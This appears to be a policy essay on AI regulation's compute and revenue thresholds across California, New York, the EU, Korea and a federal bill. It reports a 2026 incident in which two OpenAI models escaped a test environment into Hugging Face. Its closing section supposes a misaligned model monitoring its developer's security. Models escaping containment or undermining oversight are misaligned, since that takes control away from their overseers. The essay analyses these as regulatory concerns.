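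Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 compute threshold. The objection to the threshold applies equally to both bills, but they differ mainly in what they require of developers who cross it. SB 1047 would have required precautions against catastrophe, including the ability to shut a model down, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report. Because these duties are lighter, a crude threshold does less damage in SB 53.

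New York's original RAISE Act also combined 10^26 operations with compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The earlier text on the New York State Senate site had a separate provision covering models distilled from a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole article and removed the cost condition and the distillation provision.

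Dropping the cost condition made the definition broader in one respect, because a run that meets the compute threshold is covered whatever it costs. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs $140 million and meets both of the original conditions. Below about $1.42 an hour, the same run costs less than $100 million, and the original act would not have covered it. Better chips would have had the same effect.

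### South Korea's extra conditions

South Korea also uses 10^26, but compute alone does not trigger its safety duties. The AI Basic Act left the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations or more and adds conditions about how advanced the system's technology is and how seriously its risks could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. A developer whose system meets all the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

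A large but harmless system can therefore stay outside the Korean duties, which would be impossible under the American definition. Unlike the EU, though, Korea has no way to bring a system below the compute threshold into this class. The Korean rule also gives up some of the certainty that makes a compute threshold attractive, because a developer can calculate in advance how many operations training will take but not how officials will judge the risk.

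### The thresholds in practice

The European rules have been used the most, but very little of that use has tested the 10^25 presumption. Providers have had to notify the Commission since 2 August 2025. Those that put models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a provider's current obligations depend on when its model went on the market as well as on the model's size.

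The Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can evaluate models, demand documents, order corrective measures and fine providers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an overview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Mätzler reports that the first requests for information, later that month, included additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk about their heavier duties. The AI Office evidently had a provisional view of who those providers were.

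No provider is publicly known to have rebutted the presumption. Some may have tried without the public knowing, because notifications are not public and a successful rebuttal might not appear on the published list. The largest developers' public behaviour suggests that they accept the classification. For example, when the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models came out in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

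The public disputes have been about what covered companies did. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that providers needed to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that it was new to mention recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents. By mid-October, Euronews had published an article headlined *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

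Benifei's complaint points to a limit of any compute trigger. The Commission can use a company's notice that it is training a large model to decide where to look, but it depends on incident reports or its own investigations to learn what the model has done recently.

The EU's digital omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the AI Act, did not change the 10^25 procedure. The Commission's online text marks passages that the omnibus added or changed, and Articles 51 and 52 have no such marks in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the omnibus did postpone the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. High-risk systems are a separate category, defined mainly by use, and include software for screening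 job applicants.

In California, outsiders can see only the filings that companies post on their websites. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Later, on the day the Illinois House unanimously passed its bill, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to satisfy the California, New York and Illinois laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes this as a sign that the industry may be settling on a common state standard.

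In an early accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, also assumed that the law covered the developer. It alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own published framework required. OpenAI disputed this, but neither side's case depended on whether the company was above the 10^26 threshold. Incident reports under the law are confidential, and California's first anonymised summary of them isn't due until January 2027.

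### Stopping just below the line

A weakness of fixed thresholds is that a developer can stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and avoid the obligations that apply at 10^26, even though the model is practically as capable as one trained with 1.01 × 10^26. French companies respond to labour regulation in a similar way, clustering at 49 employees because many rules start at 50.

AI companies can also design to a legal threshold when enough money depends on it, as Nvidia did with its chips. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached certain limits, including 600 gigabytes per second for communication with other chips. Nvidia's A100 was at that limit, so the company sold China a version called the A800 that ran at 400. A year later, the government rewrote the rule to cover the A800 too.

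A developer that crosses the American threshold of 10^26 has much less money at stake than Nvidia, which stood to lose a large market. The developer has to publish some documents and report serious incidents. For a company below the revenue threshold, the model report is little more than a description of the product. Larger developers have more duties, but most of the leading ones were already publishing safety frameworks before the laws required it. The European duties are heavier and the fines larger, so developers probably have a stronger incentive to stay below 10^25.

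The loss from stopping below the threshold also depends on how large a model the developer wanted. Cutting a planned run from 1.1 × 10^26 to just under 10^26 gives up about a tenth of the compute. If pretraining compute grows four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff estimated in 2025, that is about three weeks of growth. Cutting a run from 5 × 10^26 gives up four-fifths of the compute, or at least a year of growth. A laboratory competing for the lead is unlikely to accept that to avoid paperwork, but a company slightly behind might.

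Companies that have already trained a model above 10^26 operations gain less by keeping new models below that line. In California, a developer that "has trained" a frontier model remains a frontier developer, whatever it trains next. It can avoid publishing a report on a new model by keeping that model below the line, but it must still report incidents with its earlier frontier models and, if it is large, maintain its framework.

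There is no good evidence that any developer has deliberately stayed below either threshold. OpenAI's open support for the Illinois law is only weak evidence against such avoidance, because a company well above the threshold loses little by endorsing the law. A cluster of models just below 10^25 or 10^26, like the cluster of French firms with 49 employees, would be more useful evidence, but public data are too imprecise to show one. Even with Epoch AI's narrowest margin of error, a model estimated at 9 × 10^25 operations could have used anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26.

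Regulators may not be able to see a cluster either, because neither the Commission nor California routinely collects compute figures for models below the threshold. The AI Office could look for clustering by asking providers of general-purpose models below the threshold for their figures, and employees can use its whistleblower tool to report that their company has understated a total.

In Europe, the Commission can still designate a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations if it turns out to be exceptionally capable. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to such models first met only shortly before enforcement began. The three American states have no similar provision, so a developer whose largest model used 9.9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under these laws, even if its own tests show that the model could help someone build a weapon.

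## How well training compute predicts catastrophic capability

The more closely dangerous abilities track training compute, the fewer dangerous models fall below a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that they track it closely enough to make compute the best available trigger. They reason that models trained with more compute are more capable in general, and that more capable models are more dangerous. They also argue that developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they finish training, and that a compute threshold spares small developers because only rich ones can afford to exceed it.

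Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because it predicts harm only indirectly, through three imperfect steps. Compute predicts a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Loss predicts what the model can do, and what it can do predicts how much harm it could cause.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, because better data and training methods were replacing raw compute. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But this example compares parameters rather than compute, and training a small model on far more text can close much of the gap in compute. Hooker also pointed out that neither the EU nor the White House had explained why it chose its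 particular threshold.

### More compute and more capability

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide better evidence in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, estimating each model's compute with the parameter formula and comparing it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then separated the effect of compute from progress shared across the field, lasting advantages of particular developers, and factors specific to each model.

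Ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 69%. Compute explained 80–90% of performance for the top-scoring models, but only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models.

The frontier figure is so high partly because the best models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, which outweighed all other influences. Two models near a legal threshold differ far less in compute, so the other influences matter a lot when a regulator compares them. Among models from the major developers, after adjusting for developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. At that ratio, an efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold, could match an inefficient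 one trained with 10^26.

On a test of difficult mathematics, the gap was 186-fold. Disclosure laws focus on particular skills, such as hacking, so the larger gap for a narrower skill suggests that a general compute threshold may predict those skills poorly.

Some of the 41-fold gap probably reflects errors in the compute estimates and models built for jobs other than answering exam questions, rather than differences in efficiency. The data also end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found the same general pattern on two benchmarks, with newer models beating older ones trained with equal compute, but it had no compute estimates for OpenAI's o1 and many other top performers. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a commenter said that compute estimates were also lacking for closed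 models, especially recent ones. The evidence is therefore thinnest for the models that the laws are most likely to cover.

### The falling compute cost of a fixed capability

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, because their algorithms and data improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold fall per year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

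If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that costs 10^26 operations today will cost 10^26 / r^t after t years. It reaches 10^25 when:

t = ln 10 / ln r

If Epoch AI's best guess is right, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in December 2026 will take 10^25 in December 2027. At the ends of Epoch's range, this tenfold drop would come as early as July 2027 or as late as April 2030.

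Other estimates vary just as widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares its results with the standard earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year. That estimate used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining, while the 2025 analysis used models from 2023 to 2025 and included some of the gains from post-training. For each level of capability, the newer analysis drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. After considering other evidence, the paper's author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year.

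| Fall in compute needed per year | Basis | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 2.1 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 20× | MIRI's overall expectation | 9 months |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months |
| 60× | MIRI's weighted average | 7 months |

The faster rates come from very few models, and a single pair can distort them. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Treating that as a month of ordinary progress would give an annual rate of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, a mistake that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. But the pretraining-only estimate leaves out much of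 what has improved since 2023. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the MIRI post thought that 16- to 26-fold was perhaps slightly high but that threefold was too low. Around tenfold a year seems a reasonable working figure, though it could be off by a factor of two or more.

The rate may also depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The study attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that improve efficiency more at larger scale. If that holds for newer methods, small developers gain less from them than the headline rates imply, and progress would slow if training runs stopped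 growing. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the study extrapolated to 10^23, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Epoch AI also notes that models improved a good deal in the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

Most of these figures describe how little compute a later developer needs to match what an earlier one has already done. Part of the reduction comes from distillation, which requires a stronger model to exist first. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A new dangerous ability is therefore still likely to appear first in a large training run by a large developer. A disclosure law with a high threshold can cover that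 first model but miss later models that match it with less compute.

Other developers may soon match a frontier model's capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking ability and found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if efficiency keeps improving, people could eventually train catastrophically dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and at the extreme on one consumer graphics chip. A compute threshold would not help at that point, however low it was set.

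All these rates concern the operations needed to train a model, not the price of using one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures how fast the cost of running models on benchmark problems is falling. Cheaper chips and competition among sellers explain part of that fall, so the study looks separately at open models and divides out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline, about threefold a year, is in the operations needed to *run* a model on a given problem. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this figure with two estimates of threefold to fourfold and notes that they agree well, but one of those estimates is for training. Only the training figure is relevant to a legal threshold. Cheaper chips also don't change the number of operations counted toward that threshold.

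### Reinforcement learning and the GPT-5 reversal

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes it as an exception, because every earlier GPT model had used more compute than the one before. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

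Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods of reinforcement learning for reasoning then let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's rough example, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. That reduces total spending from $202 million to $22 million and lowers the compute count with it.

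California and the European Commission both include reinforcement learning in the compute total, but they count an operation of reasoning training the same as an operation of pretraining, even though reasoning training added much more capability per operation at the time. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting pretraining alone, because fine-tuning then usually added only about 1% more compute. That advice is now outdated, and the regulators were right not to follow it.

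Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an earlier defence of these thresholds, relied on the observation that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. GPT-5 and some other models were exceptions. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations, so these models used less than about 6 × 10^25, a figure above the European threshold but below the American one of 10^26. These estimates are loose, but they suggest that the American threshold would have missed most of the best models of that period. Some larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat their best competitors.

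If training GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer under the American laws. But if GPT-5 was trained with fewer, it would not need its own model report, even though it was the better model.

Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. Expanding reasoning training took little extra compute only while it was a small part of the total. Once it rivals pretraining, tripling it means nearly doubling or tripling total training compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still put the long-run growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year since 2020. Over the same years, though, the relation between capability and compute has changed. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year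 for non-reasoning models.

The training total also leaves out the compute a laboratory uses for experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though the training total that the laws measure was lower.

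### Compute spent after training

A developer or user can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Both methods use inference compute, which none of the thresholds count.

Letting a model use more tokens on a task can greatly increase a dangerous skill without any change in training. The research group Lyptus tested models on hacking tasks and measured their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can manage, measured by how long it takes a human. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the same trained model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The horizon of frontier models has doubled about every 5.7 months since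 2024, so the larger budget was equivalent to around ten months of progress.

Adding inference to the legal total would not fix this, because an attacker could make a model much more dangerous with too little compute to change the total noticeably. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at 2 operations per parameter, ten million tokens take about 2 × 10^18 operations, which is one fifty-millionth of 10^26.

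Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model can reason and sample at length. That hundredfold difference is an illustration, not a measurement, and surely varies by task. Extra attempts help most where the model can check its own answers, as it often can in programming.

Caputo (2025) argued more broadly in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around ever-larger pretraining runs were losing their basis. He doubted that the AI Act's phrase about compute used for training could cover reasoning models without being stretched considerably. The Commission's later guidelines resolved part of this problem by counting reinforcement learning as training, but they could not cover the compute a customer uses later, which is not training on any reading.

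### From general capability to dangerous capability

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes the usual argument for expecting more capable models to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed. A model that is better at programming in general should also be better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The evidence is best for hacking. Hacking ability and general ability have both risen quickly, and faster since reasoning models arrived, but they do not rise in step. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate index and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. Strengths differ even between leading models with similar overall scores. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index at 166, with Claude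 Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra also set a record in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering, by 167 to 164.

Risk also depends on more than how capable a model is. Heim and Koessler list other factors, including whether a capability helps defenders more than attackers, how many people want to misuse it, and how well society can absorb an attack. A compute figure contains no information about these. Hooker adds that smaller models already produce toxic text and leak private data, which is true but has little bearing on laws about catastrophe. Heim and Koessler agree that such harms need rules that apply to models of any size.

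**Narrow biological models.** Training compute most clearly fails to predict catastrophic capability in narrow models, which can be dangerous without being generally capable. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences might help an expert design a more harmful pathogen. Because its data cover one subject, it can become very good at that subject with far less compute than a general model needs. Toner and Fist, who summarised expert workshops on regulating frontier AI in 2023, used DeepMind's protein-folding model AlphaFold as their example. They thought advanced versions of such models could pose serious risks, but left open how a law should deal with them.

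President Biden's 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, which the state laws did not adopt. Lowering the states' general threshold to 10^23 would not cover these models, because the state laws apply only to foundation models, which are trained on broad data. The AI Act's requirement of "significant generality" also excludes them, so a biological model could use 10^27 operations and still fall outside both the state laws and the Act.

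How serious this gap is depends on who would use such a model. A chatbot that explains laboratory work step by step could help a novice, whereas a sequence model mostly helps people who already know what to do with a sequence. This is a reason to worry about general models first, but it weakens as those models get better at operating specialised software for users. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models may be dangerous and would rely partly on other regulation to cover them, which works only if that regulation exists.

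### What a developer knows before training ends

The premise that developers can estimate training compute in advance has held up best, because they have to budget for large training runs. Reasoning training makes the final total less certain, since a developer may continue for as long as the results improve, but the developer can update the estimate during training.

Developers can predict how much compute a training run will use better than they can predict what the model will be able to do. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and loss, predict a model's average error fairly accurately, but not when it will learn a particular task. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that skills can seem to appear suddenly, and that performance on some tasks has fallen as models grew before improving again. Hooker concludes from the record of scaling predictions that nobody can tell whether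 a compute threshold is in the right place.

GPT-4.5 seems to have disappointed its developer despite its size. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as a disaster. If a leading laboratory can be that disappointed by its own training run, a regulator who receives a notice of planned compute learns that a large model is coming, but not much about what it will do. The notice is still useful under a disclosure law, which can require test results later.

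### Who can afford it

Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. They assumed cheap rental and left out staff and experiments. With H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, the figures are closer to $14 million and $140 million. On either estimate, the American threshold (10^26) excludes nearly all small companies and university groups, while a well-funded start-up could reach the European one (10^25).

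Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations would still take almost six years to fall to a tenth of its present level. More companies will cross the fixed thresholds as their budgets grow, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Even so, only rich developers should be able to afford runs above 10^26 for some time.

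The cost of reaching a given capability is falling much faster than the cost of compute. If the compute a capability needs falls tenfold a year and each dollar buys 49% more compute, its cost in dollars falls about 15-fold. A capability that costs $70 million to train this year would cost under $5 million next year. So the threshold still exempts small developers, as its supporters intended, but it becomes less safe to assume that those developers are harmless.

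The assumption already holds poorly for narrow models. At $2 per H100-hour, 10^23 operations cost around $140,000, and a hundred H100s could do them in a month. A university laboratory could pay for that from an ordinary research grant.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these objections but reply that critics misunderstand the thresholds' purpose. Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Developers and regulators then test those models to decide what precautions they need. The initial measure can be crude, but it must be inexpensive and available early. Other regulators also screen this way, such as American environmental officials, who check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full risk assessment.

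Using compute as a first filter, followed by testing, largely answers the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, since a company that trains a large, unremarkable model loses little by running some tests and publishing some documents. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because the second stage tests only the models that the first has caught. For this reason, Ansari wants to keep compute thresholds but combine them with something else, as do Toner and Fist. In Europe, the Commission can also designate models that fall below the threshold. The three American states have no such provision, so their laws don't cover a dangerous model that falls below their compute thresholds.

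Heim and Koessler also argue that, other things being equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold, since a crude measure should not impose heavy burdens on many companies. But Europe has both the heavier duties and the lower threshold, although it softens this by letting developers contest their classification. The American states require less, mostly publication and incident reports, so they could justifiably cover more developers than the few above 10^26 operations.

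## Revenue and spending tests for developers

The American laws use training compute to determine which developers have duties, and revenue or spending to determine how many. Lawmakers added the financial tests mainly to protect start-ups. Writing a safety framework and assessing catastrophic risks take staff, and a young company may have spent nearly all its money on one large training run. Some tests measure revenue and others measure spending, and that choice often matters more than the dollar threshold.

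### What the tests count

Total revenue is everything a company takes in from its business, whatever it sells. SB 53 uses this measure, so if a supermarket chain trained a frontier model, its grocery sales would count toward the $500 million threshold. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), does not define "gross revenues" or limit the term to sales in California.

A test based on AI-derived revenue excludes unrelated sales, such as groceries, but someone has to decide which sales come from AI. Chatbot subscriptions clearly do. It is much harder to say how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from AI, or how much of a car's price comes from its voice assistant.

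Under H.R. 9925, AI development spending includes what a company spends to develop, train, fine-tune, modify, secure and evaluate AI. The bill counts spending on any artificial intelligence, not just frontier models, so a carmaker's spending on self-driving software would count. It does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers.

Two earlier measures used a narrower figure, the cost of the computing used in training. One was SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, which set a $100 million cost condition. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that an amendment added this condition because critics expected that, as computing got cheaper, the bill would come to cover far more than the leading models.

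New York's original RAISE Act had a compute-cost condition, which the 2026 amendment replaced with California's revenue test. A laboratory with no customers that paid $140 million for a run of 10^26 operations would have met the original test. Under the amended act, the same laboratory moves down a tier and is an ordinary frontier developer with only the basic duties.

### How California arrived at $500 million

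In early July 2025, SB 53 had a compute test but no financial test. On 7 July, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed exempting smaller developers, with example cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Anthropic described these as figures it had discussed internally and invited start-ups to comment.

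The revenue figure was in the bill within weeks. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes an amendment that added a $100 million revenue threshold to spare smaller start-ups, and cites Anthropic as a source for the number. Anthropic had suggested covering developers that met either a revenue or a spending threshold, which would have included a laboratory that spent $1 billion a year and sold nothing. The amendment adopted only the revenue threshold, so it did not cover such a laboratory.

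The threshold was $500 million by 2 September, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025). A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, September's *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The $500 million figure was therefore a political compromise, and the analysis does not present it as an estimate of the revenue at which danger begins.

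The September amendments also extended the bill to developers that met the compute test but not the revenue test. These developers had no duties under the July version, but the final version created the lower tier, which gives every frontier developer some duties. The amendments meant that a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would no longer have to publish a safety framework, while one with $50 million would now have to report serious incidents.

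In SB 53's findings, legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may require more legislation. The annual review clause also directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition of a large frontier developer focused on "well-resourced" developers. A laboratory with $5 billion in the bank is well resourced in the ordinary sense, so the department could recommend a spending test under those instructions.

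### Adding a spending test

H.R. 9925 uses both revenue and spending to classify frontier developers. A developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Because these thresholds cover three years, they are lower than they look beside California's. The thresholds for a "large" developer average about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in spending.

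Anthropic (2026), in a proposal written mainly for the US federal government, again proposed that meeting either test should be enough. Its Advanced AI Framework would cover a developer that earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would apply only if the developer also builds models using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Anthropic would presumably be covered, and it has an interest in whether its competitors are too.

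| Text | Revenue | Spending | Needed | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 and New York's original act | None | Over $100 million on training compute | Spending | Not tied to a year |
| SB 53, July 2025 amendment | Over $100 million, all sources | None | Revenue | One year |
| SB 53 as enacted | Over $500 million, all sources | None | Revenue | Preceding calendar year |
| H.R. 9925, large | Over $50 million, all sources | At least $1 billion on AI development | Both | Preceding 36 months |
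| H.R. 9925, very large | Over $5 billion, all sources | At least $10 billion on AI development | Both | Preceding 36 months |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | None | Over $1 billion on advanced AI research | Spending | Last calendar year, or planned for this one |
| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Over $500 million from AI | Over $1 billion on AI research | Either | One year |

A frontier developer can be large under California's test but not under the federal bill, H.R. 9925, or the reverse. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $200 million in annual AI spending is large in California, but its three-year spending of $600 million is too low for the federal tier. A frontier developer with $30 million in annual revenue and $500 million in annual AI spending is large under the federal bill but not in California.

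If Congress passes the bill, only the result under the federal bill may matter. According to the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a clause aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The developer with $600 million in revenue would then probably no longer have to publish a framework.

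The upper federal tier adds a different kind of duty. A large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework. A very large developer would also need an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework is good enough and report at least every six months. Only the second check would identify a weak framework, since a company can follow a weak framework perfectly.

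### Look-back periods

California tests revenue from the preceding calendar year, which makes the test easy to apply but slow to cover a fast-growing company. Suppose a frontier developer takes in $100 million in its first year of sales, $450 million in its second and $2 billion in its third. It becomes a large frontier developer only at the start of its fourth year, after a year in which its revenue was four times the threshold.

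Under H.R. 9925, the same company would pass $50 million about halfway through its first year. If it had already spent $1 billion on AI, it would move up a tier on the first day of the next month, because status is recalculated monthly. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework, or until a year after the bill's enactment, whichever is later.

The longer window also makes it harder to leave the tier. A company can drop out of California's upper tier after one bad calendar year, while the federal test would still count sales from almost three years earlier. The longer window seems right for this purpose, because a failing company still has its models and may have fewer people guarding them.

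Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause also includes a company that plans to spend more than $1 billion in the current year. This is the only forward-looking test in the table, and it would cover a newly funded laboratory from the start. It would be harder to enforce because a regulator would need to see the company's budget.

### Affiliates

Without an affiliate rule, a technology group could put its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales and avoid any revenue test. SB 53 therefore counts the revenue of the developer's affiliates along with its own. An affiliate is anyone who "directly or indirectly" controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. The duties still fall on the developer, and the parent company's sales only help determine the developer's tier.

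Neither SB 53 nor H.R. 9925 defines "control". A majority shareholder plainly has it. The difficult case is an investor that owns 40% of a laboratory, supplies its chips and sells its models to customers. The total includes all of the investor's revenue if this counts as control; otherwise that revenue is excluded, and the laboratory may have very little of its own.

H.R. 9925 also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It defines affiliates only by control "through an intermediary", omitting California's word "directly". Read literally, the definition covers a parent that owns a laboratory through a holding company but not one that owns it outright. A laboratory with $3 billion in spending and no outside sales could then stay in the lowest tier even if a parent with enormous revenue owned it outright. A court might reject that reading, but Congress could easily remove the doubt by copying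 California's wording.

### The argument for regulating companies

The tests described so far add a company's finances to a compute threshold. In a paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for making the company itself the main target. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They discuss how a law should choose whom to cover and don't endorse any particular set of duties.

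It begins with the claim that much of the danger comes from what a developer does rather than from the properties of any one model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such problems. A rule about the properties of models would not address any of these failures.

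A developer could also use an unreleased model internally to trade on financial markets, where the risk would depend on the other software, strategies and staff involved as well as the model. Models can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, alongside a much weaker model that has such information. Testing each model separately could miss what the two could do together.

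Problems can also spread within a company. If a model with goals its developer did not intend helps train later models or monitor the company's security, one failure affects everything the model helped build or monitor. OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which two models escaped a test environment, somewhat supports this part of the argument because the failure involved the company's testing arrangements as well as the models.

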